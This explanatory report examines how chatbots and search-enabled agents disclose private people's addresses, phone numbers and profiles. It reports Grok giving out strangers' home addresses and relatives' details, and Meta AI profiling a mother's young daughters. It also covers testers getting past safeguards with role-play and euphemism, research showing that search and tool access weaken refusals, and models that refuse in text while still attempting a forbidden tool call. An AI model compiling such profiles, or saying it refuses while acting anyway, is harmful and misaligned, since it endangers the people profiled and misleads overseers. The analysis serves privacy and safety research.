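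These experiments concern a user's own records, so they apply only partly to profiling a stranger. An agent compiling a profile usually can't ask the subject. When Biéchy and colleagues made the user unavailable, use of confidential sources rose to 45% on average, and from 10% to 42% for gpt-oss-120b. They did not test the instruction or the labels under that condition, which is the closest to profiling.

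Web pages also don't come with reliable labels for how intrusive they are. A developer could label some sources, such as websites that sell home addresses, and tell an agent to avoid them. Such labels would not help with pages that reveal private information only when combined.

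## Asking public chatbots for addresses and phone numbers

Most people use language models through public chatbots such as ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Two technology sites and a privacy group tested whether these chatbots would give out addresses and phone numbers. *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* (Dupré, December 2025) reports what Grok did with 33 names that Futurism reporters gave it. *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, January 2026) describes a test of four chatbots for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group. *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (Novak, May 2026), published in Gizmodo, describes how Novak asked five chatbots for his own phone number.

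| Test | Date | Products | Names tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dupré, Futurism | December 2025 | Grok (free web version) | 33 |
| Dupré, Futurism | December 2025 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude | Not reported |
| Sherman, EPIC | January 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash, ChatGPT (GPT-5.2), Claude Sonnet 4.5, Meta AI | None |
| Novak, Gizmodo | May 2026 | ChatGPT, Grok, Claude, Perplexity, Gemini | 1 (his own) |

The chatbots failed by disclosing correct details about the person, giving out somebody else's details, or explaining how to find a person without giving an address. The tests measured how publicly available products behaved, with whatever filters the companies had added. Nobody repeated the requests with web search off, so the tests don't show whether search made any product less likely to refuse.

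### Thirty-three names in Grok

None of the 33 people were public figures, and the reporters gave Grok no reason for wanting their addresses. Grok returned a correct, current home address for ten of them, an out-of-date address for seven and a correct work address for four. In a dozen other cases it returned other people's details. It refused only once, although xAI's terms of service prohibited using Grok to violate someone's privacy.

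These counts don't quite add up. The first four groups already total 33, which leaves no room for the refusal. "A dozen" may be approximate, or some categories may overlap. The discrepancy is too small to change the result.

Grok often gave more than the reporters had asked for, including current phone numbers, email addresses, and the names and addresses of relatives. A request for one fact could produce much of a personal profile. According to Futurism's screenshots, which Sherman examined, some of the home addresses came from a data broker, a company that collects and sells people's data. This suggests that Grok retrieved the addresses from the web rather than recalling them from training.

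The test shows that a free product gave out private people's home addresses, but it doesn't reliably measure how often this happened. If the 33 names were a random sample, ten successes would be consistent with a true rate between about 17% and 47%. Dupré doesn't explain how the reporters chose the names, so even that range may be too narrow. Someone with a rare name and a long record on data-broker sites is probably much easier to find than someone with a common name who has just moved.

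ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all declined similar requests and cited privacy. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, by contrast, commercial models with ordinary search never refused to profile a named researcher. The difference may be that a plain demand for a home address probably resembles the examples in refusal training more closely than a request for everything public about an academic does. Futurism's article does not say whether the three chatbots had search available or how many names the reporters tried on them.

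In two cases, Grok displayed a pair of answers for the reporters to choose between, both listing names, addresses and contact information. Companies often collect users' preferences this way and use them in later training. If xAI did so here, either choice would have favoured a reply that disclosed addresses, because neither option was a refusal.

### One reporter's own phone number

Novak tested more products than Futurism did, but with only one name. He asked each chatbot for his phone number and sometimes pressed it with an invented excuse.

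| Chatbot | Request for his phone number | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Gave a real number he no longer used | Gave a former home address, and a number for another man of the same name |
| Grok | Refused, even when he said it was a matter of life and death | Noted that he was asking for his own number |
| Claude | Refused, even when he said he had been given it before | – |
| Perplexity | Refused repeatedly | Gave his username on Signal, a messaging app |
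| Gemini | Refused | Gave email addresses he had made public, and named him as the owner of a number he gives out freely |

ChatGPT's answer seems to have come from a PDF of a records request that Novak sent to a US government agency in 2016, which included both the phone number and the address. A model is unlikely to have memorised such an obscure file, so ChatGPT more likely found it through web search. Novak also describes ChatGPT as doing a search.

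The phone number and address were old, so the immediate risk was small. But ChatGPT gave out the number while stating that it couldn't verify whether the number was still in use. If Novak had kept the same number and home, the same answer would have exposed both.

Perplexity's and Gemini's replies depended heavily on which details each product treats as private. Perplexity withheld the phone number but supplied a Signal username, which is also a way to contact someone. Gemini withheld the number when Novak started from the name, but supplied the name when he started from a number. This did Novak no harm, since he publishes that number, and it might even be useful to somebody receiving calls from an unknown person. But a stalker with a number and no name could use the same function, and a test that only starts with a name would miss it.

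Perplexity also replaced one email address with a placeholder saying that the address was protected. Novak took this for censorship, but Perplexity may have copied the placeholder from a web page, since Cloudflare, which many websites use for security, shows a similar one to automated visitors. In that case, the website protected the address, much as Kim and colleagues had proposed, and the chatbot had no address to withhold.

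Novak also questions how private such details are, because American cities once delivered phone books to every home with nearly every resident's name, number and address. This is a reasonable objection to treating any disclosed address as a serious breach. But a phone book covered one area, so a reader had to know roughly where the person lived, and it didn't list their employer, past addresses or children. Grok supplied all of these for some of the people in Futurism's test.

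### Why Grok's two results differ

Grok refused 1 of 33 requests in December and the only request reported in May. Chance is a possible but unlikely explanation for the difference. If Grok's refusal rate had stayed at 1 in 33, it would have had about a 3% chance of refusing Novak's first request. However, the December result is also consistent with a true rate as high as 16%.

The requests also differed, since Futurism asked for addresses and Novak asked Grok for a phone number. That probably doesn't explain the refusal on its own, because in December Grok often included phone numbers that nobody had requested. More importantly, Novak was asking about himself, and Grok noted this, perhaps because his account had his name on it. Novak is also a journalist with a long public record, whereas none of Futurism's 33 people were public figures.

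xAI may also have changed the product after the bad publicity. The company didn't respond to Futurism, and Novak reports no statement from it, so there is no direct evidence of a fix. He also doesn't specify which version of Grok he used or whether it searched the web before refusing. Someone would need to try the original kind of request again, with many names, to find out whether Grok had become stricter about private people's addresses.

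ChatGPT changed in the opposite direction, declining Futurism's requests in December but giving out Novak's old details in May. The source of the details may have mattered, since a reporter's correspondence with a government agency looks more professional than a data broker's listing. The change could also be ordinary variation between requests. Grok would have ranked last among the products in the December test, and ChatGPT would have ranked last in the May test.

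### When the details belong to someone else

A wrong answer can expose someone the user never asked about. When Novak asked ChatGPT for another number in California, it gave him the number of another man with the same name in the Los Angeles area. In Futurism's test, Grok often returned a list of people with similar names and their supposed addresses, then prompted the user for more information to narrow the search.

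When these answers list a person's correct address, they disclose it even if the user wanted someone else. If the address is wrong, an angry visitor may turn up at a house whose occupants have no connection to either person. A score based only on accuracy would still count these answers as relatively safe, because they failed to find the person the user wanted.

Refusals can prevent a chatbot from disclosing a private person's details when a user asks for them, but they are less useful when the request is innocent. Novak summarises a report by Eileen Guo in MIT Technology Review about a software developer in Israel who began receiving customer service calls after Gemini gave out his number. The callers apparently wanted a company's help line. A chatbot should answer that request, but it should first check that the number belongs to the company.

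Guo's article also covered research by a doctoral student and two collaborators into how chatbots can find personal information, according to the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People’s Real Phone Numbers* (2026). The lab described the research as ongoing in May 2026. One developer's experience can't establish how common such errors are, but a systematic study could help.

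### Explaining how to find someone

Sherman asked four chatbots whether they could provide someone's home address, without naming anyone. All four refused, but without a name they had no address to look up or withhold. The refusals show how the chatbots responded to a general question, but not what they would have done with a real name and search results.

He then asked Gemini and ChatGPT where else he might find an address. Both gave general guidance and warnings against stalking and harassment. Gemini named specific companies that sell such information, and ChatGPT did so after one more question.

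Task decomposition hides the user's purpose, but here the refused request was still in the conversation when each model wrote its guidance, so the model could have connected the two. A filter that checked the output for personal information would have found none, because the guidance identified nobody.

It's less clear that the models should have refused the second question. Someone who wants to remove their own address from the web or find a lost relative needs to know where addresses might appear. Sherman acknowledges that a search engine could supply the same information, but he objects that chatbots make it easier to follow and that they reach a very large number of people. That is a fair concern, but general guidance still leaves the user to do the search, whereas Grok searched and returned the address.

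A chatbot has a much stronger reason to refuse when the user reveals a harmful aim. Later in the week of the first Grok report, Dupré reported that Grok had also given detailed advice on finding and approaching people when Futurism tested it with requests about stalking.

### When the product suggested the question

Dupré (2026), in *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook*, reported that a mother in Utah had posted a video of herself singing in a car with one of her two young daughters. In September 2026, Meta AI, the assistant in Facebook and Instagram, displayed a suggestion beneath the Facebook copy of the video, without being asked, that users ask who the child was.

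The mother selected the suggestion, and the assistant named both daughters. It then suggested a question about their ages, which it answered using relatives' birthday posts and birth announcements. It also estimated the girls' school years and listed their favourite books, beaches and walking routes, according to TRT Haber's *Annenin paylaşımı Meta'yı değişikliğe zorladı*, a report from Turkey's public broadcaster. Another suggested question was where the mother lived. Marketplace's *How a Meta AI prompt changed one mom’s approach to online privacy* (2026) quotes her video about the episode, in which she said the assistant told her it was pinpointing her location.

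Each click sent a question, so the assistant could have refused to answer. But refusal is a strange safeguard when the same product has just suggested the question. Meta AI had refused Sherman's request for an address in January, but a test using only questions the tester typed would not have shown what questions Meta AI might suggest.

A Meta spokesperson said the feature had "missed the mark" and should not have suggested such personal questions, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Did Meta Change Its AI After Tracking Children's Data?* (2026). Meta said it had changed the system and that answers drew only on information the user could already see.

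That limit should stop a stranger from using the assistant to read a grandmother's private posts. The mother could probably see more of her relatives' posts than most people, so her experience doesn't show what a stranger would have received. But the limit doesn't stop the assistant from combining posts that a user can already see. Someone with access to ten years of family posts may never have compiled them into a list of the children's names, ages and favourite places.

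The mother told Futurism that none of her existing posts on the account had made her daughters' names public, but Meta said the assistant might have used videos in which she had named them. If Meta is right, names spoken in a video had become as easy to find as names in a caption. The mother also said the assistant had shown a photo she deleted years earlier. Meta replied that she had deleted it shortly before making her video about the episode, and that a temporary fault had kept it visible.

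Nobody outside the company has settled these disputes, and some records of the incident omit them. The OECD's *Meta AI Prompts Raise Privacy Concerns After Profiling Children* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, states as fact that the prompts revealed deleted photos. The OECD's *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* (2025) likewise summarises the Grok disclosures. Both summaries are labelled "AI generated" and are better used to find news coverage than as independent confirmation.

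### Fixes and investigations

Meta's fix applied to the suggested questions, but its public statements don't make clear whether the assistant would still answer the same questions if a user typed them. On September 10, the mother asked what exactly Meta had fixed and which safeguards had failed, according to *حریم خصوصی کاربران اینستاگرام زیر ذره‌بین هوش مصنوعی متا*, the Iranian agency Mehr News' account of CNET's reporting. Mehr News adds that the feature could still base suggestions on public messages, images on the web and users' earlier posts.

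In November 2026, Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, and other states opened an investigation into Muse, Meta's AI agent, which can connect to a user's other apps. MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026) attributes the investigation to reports that Muse had profiled users and shown them other people's bank balances. Meta had 30 days to answer a civil investigative demand, a formal request for information, according to 96.7 KISS FM's *Montana AG Knudsen Opens Multistate Probe Into Meta's Muse AI Over Privacy*. If the reports about bank balances are correct, the main failure was in controlling who could access which account, which training the model to refuse more requests would not fix.

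Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies in the same month over Grok's ability to create sexualised images, not over addresses. Virginia states in its complaint that Grok's published instructions included "assume good intent", according to HeadTopics' *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. If the same instruction applied when Futurism ran its test, it could help explain why Grok gave strangers' addresses to users who offered no reason for wanting them.

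Sherman mostly blames data brokers, who choose to put public records online under people's names and sell them. He hopes AI companies will improve their chatbots' answers, but thinks they are unlikely to stop lobbying for the right to scrape public records, because their businesses depend on scraping. Restricting brokers would protect people from every chatbot, including those whose developers ignore the problem. But it would not have removed Novak's old address if ChatGPT did find it in a records request to a government agency.

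## What developers forbid and what they test before release

AI companies publish two kinds of privacy rule. Some describe how a model should behave, and companies use these to guide training. Others are terms that users accept, and companies warn or ban people who break them. A rule for users can depend on why somebody wants a profile, but a model usually receives only the request.

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. The October 27, 2025 version has a section on protecting people's privacy (OpenAI, 2025). That December, OpenAI added principles for teenage users (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025). Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) also sets out how its model should behave, but it mostly describes factors for the model to weigh, along with some things it should never do.

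OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) set the conditions for users. OpenAI's current version took effect on November 20, 2026. Anthropic's took effect on November 12, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms.

| Document | Applies to | What it restricts | Role of purpose or consent |
|---|---|---|---|
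| OpenAI's Model Spec | The model | Giving out private or sensitive information, even if it is online | A good reason does not create an exception |
| OpenAI's usage policies | Users | Aggregating, profiling or distributing private or sensitive information | Depends on the person's authorization |
| Anthropic's constitution | The model | Few fixed rules; the model weighs competing factors | Left largely to the model's judgment |
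| Anthropic's usage policy | Users | Compiling personal data into profiles or dossiers | Depends on purpose, and in one clause also on the subject's agreement |
| Google's prohibited-use policy | Users | Tracking people, or using personal data unlawfully | Depends on consent, with exceptions for public benefit |

### What OpenAI tells its models

The Model Spec instructs the model not to give out private or sensitive information about people, "even if the information is available somewhere online". OpenAI labels this a "root" rule, which neither developers nor users can override. Whether information counts as private depends partly on context. In one example, the model should provide the Toronto mayor's office phone number and email address but decline a follow-up request for her personal mobile number.

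OpenAI also marks several refusals as mistakes. For example, a model violates the Spec if it cites privacy to refuse a request for a list of estate agents in a Texas city, presumably because estate agents want customers to find them.

OpenAI's example closest to profiling involves an invented company, Acme. A user who wants to propose a partnership asks for a list of everyone who works there, with their email and home addresses, phone numbers, social security numbers and credit card details. OpenAI rejects both a flat refusal and a reply in which the model plans how to gather each employee's details from several sources. It accepts a reply in which the model declines to share the sensitive items and suggests another way to approach the company. The rejected plan is a violation even though the model has not yet found any details, so OpenAI seems to object to collecting them as well as disclosing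 them.

The Acme request is an easy case because the user lists items that are obviously private. Neither the rule nor its examples cover a user who asks for everything public about a private person. A model that follows the Spec should leave the choir singer's home address out of a profile. The Spec is much less clear on whether the model should also leave out where she spends her Tuesday evenings.

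The Spec has one exception that matters for re-identification. If a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers, the model should produce it. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the data, so reformatting it adds very little risk. The model must not look up further details or fill in missing ones.

That reasoning is sound when a model reformats text but weaker when it combines records. In the InferLink test by Ko and colleagues, the user supplied both tables, so the model needed no outside information to match an anonymous record to a customer. The exception allows models to analyse text that users provide, so it might cover the match. But the user did not already have the link between the two records, and the potential harm came from that link.

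### One request under three usage policies

Suppose a man asks a chatbot for everything public about the choir singer and keeps the result to himself. Under OpenAI's usage policies, he may not "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute" people's private or sensitive information without their authorization. The singer hasn't authorized anything, so he breaks this rule if the profile contains such information. OpenAI separately forbids evaluating or classifying people by their personal traits, which includes inferring sensitive attributes. An estimate of her income or health might break that rule even if it came from harmless posts.

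Anthropic's policy depends much more on his reasons. One clause covers compiling a profile from several sources to sell, license or disclose to third parties without the subject's "awareness and agreement", but only if the profile also serves some other prohibited use. He is keeping the profile, so this clause doesn't apply to him. Another clause forbids compiling dossiers, or identifying people from anonymous activity, "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm to the target". Under these clauses, he may therefore compile the profile to plan a school reunion but not to stalk her. Anthropic also prohibits collecting private information, such as non-public contact details, without permission.

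Anthropic's wording for agents is stricter. *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* (2026) prohibits using them to create profiles based on people's sensitive characteristics or "personal circumstances", and does not mention motive. Read literally, this could cover almost any profile of a private person, including one for a reunion. But Anthropic presents the prohibition as an illustration of its main policy, so that policy's conditions about purpose may still apply. The guidance also dates from March, before the current policy took effect.

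Google has no explicit rule on compiling facts about a person. It prohibits tracking or monitoring people without their consent, and using personal data without "legally-required consent". Solove and Hartzog point out that many US state privacy laws exempt information that is already public, so the law may not require the singer's consent. Compiling a single profile also isn't clearly tracking. Google would have firmer grounds to act if the man used the profile to harass or intimidate her, since its policy forbids both.

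A written rule also doesn't guarantee how a product behaves. In December 2025, Grok gave Futurism's reporters private people's home addresses, although xAI's terms prohibited using Grok to violate someone's privacy. The company has since changed its name, according to SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service*, and its Acceptable Use Policy is now dated August 14, 2026.

### What OpenAI tested in deep research

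OpenAI knew about the risk of aggregation when it released its deep research mode in February 2025. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), a report on the product's safety testing, says that scattered personal details can together give "an unexpectedly comprehensive view" of someone's life, and that deep research could make them easier to assemble and misuse.

In response, OpenAI updated its policies on personal data, wrote new training data and tests for the product, added a blocklist and monitored for abuse. It did not disclose what was on the blocklist. Blocking data brokers' websites could keep many people's addresses from being retrieved, while blocking individual names would protect only the people listed.

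A blocklist of websites would also address a gap left by filtering training data. In an August document on consumer privacy, OpenAI (2025) states that it excludes known personal data aggregators from training, but a search tool could still retrieve their pages.

OpenAI also lists classifiers and filters that check the model's output for disallowed content, such as instructions for violence. It does not list them among its privacy measures, although an output check could catch facts that emerge only when the model combines its sources.

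The system card includes several tests that bear on personal information:

| Test | What it measured | Was browsing on? | Result for the released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data, 55 handwritten prompts | Following OpenAI's policies | Not stated | 0.96 |
| Personal data, 200 synthetic prompts | Following OpenAI's policies | Not stated | 0.98 |
| Excessive refusal | Answering harmless prompts on safety topics | Not stated | 0.86 |
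| PersonQA | Correct answers to questions about people | Not stated | 0.86 |
| Risky advice | Which of two models testers judged safer | Yes | Safer than GPT-4o in 59.2% of comparisons |

On the personal data prompts, a version that OpenAI calls "rails free", presumably the model without the new safeguards, scored 0.69 on the handwritten set and 0.78 on the synthetic one. If the scores are shares of prompts handled correctly, the safeguards reduced failures from about 17 to 2 of the handwritten prompts and from 44 to 4 of the synthetic ones. But there were only 55 handwritten prompts, so the true failure rate on similar requests could be as high as about 12% even with the safeguards.

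It is harder to tell what the model got right, because OpenAI does not describe how it graded the answers, whether any run had several steps, or how many prompts asked for a profile and how many for a single fact such as an address. OpenAI was able to test with browsing, since it turned browsing on for the risky-advice test and ran some of its other safety tests with and without it. If browsing was off for the personal data prompts, the scores are weak evidence of how the model behaves when it has search results.

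The tests also measured whether the model followed OpenAI's policies, so the scores reflect the risk of aggregation only as far as the policies addressed it. A model could refuse every request for a home address, earn a perfect score, and still write a long report on someone's routine if the policies allowed it. A rule against giving out home addresses would not have stopped deep research from disclosing the cat's name in Mireshghallah and Li's example.

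The model's high scores without the safeguards are also ambiguous. The test may have included harmless questions, which even an unprotected model would answer correctly. Or the model may have learned to refuse from older safety data, since OpenAI had long trained its models to refuse requests for private information. If refusal was the correct response to every prompt, a model that refused everything would have scored 1.0.

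OpenAI tested for excessive refusal, and deep research did better than GPT-4o (0.71) and o1 (0.79), an earlier reasoning model. But OpenAI's example is a request to translate a sentence about building a bomb, and it reports no separate score for legitimate questions about people.

PersonQA comes closest to such a score, although OpenAI used it to measure factual errors, not privacy. It covers 18 categories of facts about people. Deep research answered 86% of the questions correctly, compared with 50% for GPT-4o and 55% for o1. OpenAI found that some of deep research's answers were more current than the answer key, including one about the number of children a well-known person had.

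The same skill could therefore raise a model's score on PersonQA and lower its score for personal data. A model might be right to give a correct, recent answer about a famous person's children but to withhold one about the choir singer's. A test of a search-enabled model would need to include both kinds of person, because a model could score well on famous people alone by answering everything, or on people like the choir singer alone by refusing everything.

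External testers also tried to get around the model's safeguards in areas including personal information. They succeeded in some cases with tactics such as role-play and euphemism. OpenAI does not give separate results for privacy.

OpenAI's scores are also hard to check against the profiling study by Chen and colleagues, which reported no results for OpenAI's deep research mode. In July 2025, OpenAI released an agent that combined deep research with a remote browser and access to users' own files (*ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025). The February scores may not hold for this agent because it can reach much more information.

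### Good reasons to look someone up

Researching a person is often legitimate, and requiring the subject's consent doesn't always make sense. A reporter investigating a company director can't ask the director for permission to compile a list of his business interests. Anthropic exempts journalism from its ban on surveillance, as long as the work isn't a cover for a prohibited purpose such as harassment. Google allows exceptions where "substantial benefits to the public" outweigh the harms. OpenAI's usage policies don't mention journalism, but the company can grant exceptions to approved partners.

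A tenant checking a landlord has a similar claim. Landlords often ask tenants for references and proof of income, while tenants may know almost nothing about the person who will hold their deposit. Someone entering a business partnership may want to know about past bankruptcies or lawsuits. Both users need only part of a profile, such as property ownership and court judgments. A model could provide that part and leave out details such as the landlord's children and exercise routine, much as OpenAI recommends in the Acme example.

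Finding a lost relative is a harder case because the user wants to know where the person is. The relative may be pleased to hear from a brother, or may have moved away to escape him, and a model that sees only the brother's request can't tell which. It could still help without revealing an address, for example by explaining how to send a message through an organisation that asks the relative first. In OpenAI's mayor example, the model similarly offers to help the user make contact through official channels.

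People who want to know what strangers can find out about them have the strongest claim to a profile, since the user and the subject are the same person. The volunteers in the study by Chen and colleagues used their profiles to ask websites to remove material. But it is hard to prove that the user is the subject. OpenAI addresses this problem in another part of the Model Spec, where a user describes himself and asks the model to change his vote. The model should not tailor its persuasion to him, because anyone could then get around the rule by posing as the person they wanted to manipulate. A stalker could pose as the subject of a profile just as easily. A product could reduce this risk by requiring evidence of identity, such as control of an email address already linked to the person.

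OpenAI's usage policies also forbid "unsolicited safety testing" without defining the phrase. Depending on how the company interprets it, the ban could discourage outside researchers from running privacy tests like those that have exposed failures in its products.

### Whether existing services make refusals pointless

Data brokers already sell addresses and relatives' names, so a refusal may inconvenience honest users without stopping a determined stalker. OpenAI accepts a version of this argument for text the user supplies, since the user already has the information, but rejects it for information that is merely online. That distinction is reasonable because the user doesn't yet have the online information, and many people would never find it without help.

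How much weight the argument deserves depends on how often people misuse a type of request and how much difference the model makes. Suppose that a share q of the users who make the request intend harm. An answer gives each honest user a benefit B and lets each of the others do additional harm H, beyond what they could have done without the model. Answering does more good than harm on average if

(1 − q)B > qH, or equivalently q < B / (B + H)

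If the additional harm (H) were 99 times the benefit, answering would be justified only if the share of malicious requests (q) were below one in 100. These numbers are invented, and q would be very hard to measure, but the formula still helps explain why reasonable people disagree. Someone who thinks mainly of addresses that brokers already sell will estimate that H is small and favour answering.

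H is probably larger for a full profile. A broker's listing may include an address, but an agent can also combine posts, schedules and photographs to work out a person's routine, which nobody has put up for sale. The agent's speed and low cost let more people who intend harm build profiles, but they also help the tenant and the reporter, so automation raises B as well. A partial answer can preserve most of B while removing much of H, provided the model can identify which facts the stated purpose requires.

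A stated purpose is also easy to invent. OpenAI's Model Spec allows no "good cause" exception for sensitive personal data, which prevents users from talking a model into disclosing it with a false reason but also means that a true reason doesn't help. Anthropic's policy, as written, is fairer to honest users, but if its model applied the policy's distinction, it would have to guess users' motives.

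Companies could instead check some users in advance. Anthropic already lets security and life-science researchers apply for access with adjusted safeguards. A similar programme could work for newsrooms, which have reputations to protect and names and addresses that a company can check. It would be less practical for a tenant with a single question, who would probably not finish the application.

Monitoring can also reveal misuse that is not apparent from a single request. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page describes a combination of automated systems and human review, and OpenAI and Anthropic also monitor for misuse. An account that compiles hundreds of profiles should stand out, but a stalker might need only one profile and would already have it by the time anyone reviewed his account.

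## Why search changes whether a model refuses

Six explanations could account for the lower refusal rates of search-enabled models:

- Some refusals without tools are really inability, which search removes.
- Developers teach refusal in conversations, and it carries over poorly to tool calls.
- Retrieved text turns the request into an ordinary summarising job.
- The model treats whatever a search returns as public and therefore fine to repeat.
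- No single step of a divided task shows its purpose.
- The product around the model decides, through its system prompt, filters and search service.

Several of these explanations could be true at once, and they call for different remedies. For example, more refusal training would not affect abstentions. Most of the relevant research uses requests for dangerous information or illegal acts, so its findings may not apply to personal profiles.

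### The same drop with other kinds of request

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents related to a question and adds them to the model's context, so the model doesn't choose when to search. The researchers asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five paragraphs from Wikipedia. Adding the paragraphs raised the share of unsafe answers from 0.3% to 9.2% for Llama-3-8B. The paper's figures imply a rise from 3.6% to about 13% for GPT-4o, but only from 0.3% to about 1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

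*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared how often GPT-4o-mini and four small open-weight models refused requests on their own and as agents that could search Wikipedia or the web. The requests came from four test sets, two on bias and two on harm. Without added safety instructions, the agents refused less often in all 60 comparisons, though the size of the drop varied widely. On one set of harmful requests, Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-4o-mini each refused 96% of the time without search. As web agents, they refused 55% and 89% of the time, respectively. Safety instructions usually raised the agents' refusal rates, but rarely to the level of the models without search.

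### Inability that looks like refusal

If models refuse because they don't have the answer, they should stop refusing when search supplies it and keep refusing when it doesn't. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) tested something close to this in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, using 346 harmful questions. They chose the documents themselves, so search engine quality didn't affect the results. The table shows how often each model gave the correct, harmful answer.

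| Model | No documents | Document with the answer | Same topic, no answer | Unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Access to the answer greatly changed how every model responded. With unrelated documents, more of the refusals cited missing information. For example, Phi-4 without documents declined a question about causing fatal car accidents because the subject was inappropriate, but when given documents about gardening, it said only that they didn't cover the question. A simple count of refusals would include both replies.

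A weak model can also look safe because it can't complete the task. Gemma-7B gave few unsafe answers in the RAG test by An and colleagues, but it also declined 22.2% of harmless questions. Among the ten agents Zhang and colleagues tested, those that completed more tasks tended to retrieve more unneeded personal data.

Inability can't explain everything, though. In 94.7% of cases, the Wikipedia paragraphs contained no harmful answer, and 81.8% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers came after such paragraphs. An and colleagues read a sample of these answers and found that models sometimes added harmful details from their training, so they had been able to answer without search. The KAIST emails are another counterexample, since a model can write a fraudulent message without searching.

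One agent's refusal rates changed little when Yu and colleagues improved its search, even though better search should have lowered them further. The improved agent found 49.7% of the relevant documents in a separate test, up from 16.8%.

Models know very little about most private individuals, so inability probably explains more of the drop that Chen and colleagues found than of the drops in the general studies.

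### Refusals learned in conversation

If models mainly learn to refuse in conversation, refusals should weaken as soon as a tool appears in the context, before any search takes place. Rodríguez and colleagues tested this by changing the set-up one step at a time, using harmful tasks and eight open-weight models. These are the refusal rates for three of them:

| Set-up | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 32B | Gemma 4 12B |
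|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 94.1% | 96.8% | 93.5% |
| Agent-style instruction, no tools | 96.3% | 96.9% | 94.0% |
| Tools listed, but the model must reply in prose | 39.5% | 73.0% | 85.0% |
| The model must call a tool | 9.6% | 29.5% | 78.0% |

Across the eight models, the full change lowered refusal rates by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. Listing the tools produced 35% to 88% of that drop, even though the model still had to reply in prose. A smaller check with privacy-related requests showed a similar pattern.

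Part of the difference may again arise because a model without tools can't carry out tasks that need them. The scoring also differed, since a language model judged the conversations while software checked the tool calls.

The models still recognised harmful requests when they had tools. The researchers built a measure of harmfulness from the models' internal activity during conversations. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this measure scored between 0.76 and 0.91 at separating harmful tool requests from harmless ones. The tools therefore seem to have weakened the link between recognising harm and refusing. Gupta and colleagues tried to repair that link by restoring refusal-related activity to the level it had without tools. This prevented between 13% and 90% of unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool.

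*Mind the GAP* (2026), by Cartagena and Teixeira, reports that all six frontier models they tested sometimes refused in text while attempting a forbidden tool call.

Teaching a model to refuse in text can also reduce its harmful tool calls, so the strongest version of this explanation, that such training has no effect on tool calls, is wrong. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal and colleagues trained seven models on 80 written refusals and 80 ordinary replies, none of which contained tool calls. In three models, the rate of tool calls on harmful requests then fell by 20 to 62 percentage points, while the rate on harmless requests stayed at about 95% or more. The training damaged ordinary tool use in the other four.

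Developers can also train a model for safety while it uses search. *SafeSearch* (2025) describes an agent trained this way that refused fewer than 15% of 300 harmless requests from a test of excessive refusal. However, *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search is Unsafe* (Yang, Padarha and colleagues, 2025) found that refusals were fragile in models trained to search.

### Retrieved text as something to summarise

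Once a web page is in the model's context, a harmful question can look like a request to summarise the page. If this lowers refusals, pages the user pastes in should lower them too, and pages on the subject of the question should lower them more than unrelated pages.

*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) compared these cases in eight open-weight models. GPT-4o scored each reply from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance with the harmful request).

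| How the page reached the model | Average score |
|---|---|
| No page | 1.80 |
| Pasted into the request | 2.47 |
| Fetched one turn earlier, before the harmful request | 2.44 |
| Fetched in response to the harmful request | 2.66 |
| Unrelated page, fetched in response to the harmful request | 1.72 |

Pasting in the page produced 0.67 of the total 0.86-point rise, or about 78%, so for these models the text mattered more than the tool call. Fetching the page in response to the harmful request added a little more, perhaps because a model is less likely to refuse a task it has already started. The result for unrelated pages suggests that extra text alone doesn't cause the rise.

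Even pages that argued against the harmful act raised the average score to 2.25. The replies often included harmful details that weren't in those pages, so those details must have come from the model. An and colleagues suspect that an instruction to synthesise documents doesn't match the situations in which models learned to refuse. If so, safety training that covers too few kinds of task is the cause in both this explanation and the previous one.

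*Relevance as a Vulnerability* and the study by Indira Saravanan and Fraser agree on the three models they both tested. In both studies, on-topic documents without the answer made Qwen2.5 7B much more harmful but had little effect on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The overall results still seem to conflict, because such documents clearly raised harmful output in only one of Indira Saravanan and Fraser's five models. But half of the eight models in *Relevance as a Vulnerability* are versions of Qwen2.5, so its averages probably overstate the effect on models in general.

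The effect was also smaller in several commercial models. Pages opposing the harmful act raised the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and a Claude Sonnet model by less than 0.1 points, and those of two Gemini models by 0.39 and 0.61.

Summarising pages about a person looks much more like ordinary work than explaining how to make a bomb, so the effect on profiles could be larger. These studies can't confirm that. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out privacy requests because they assumed Wikipedia contains no private information.

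### Public and therefore permissible

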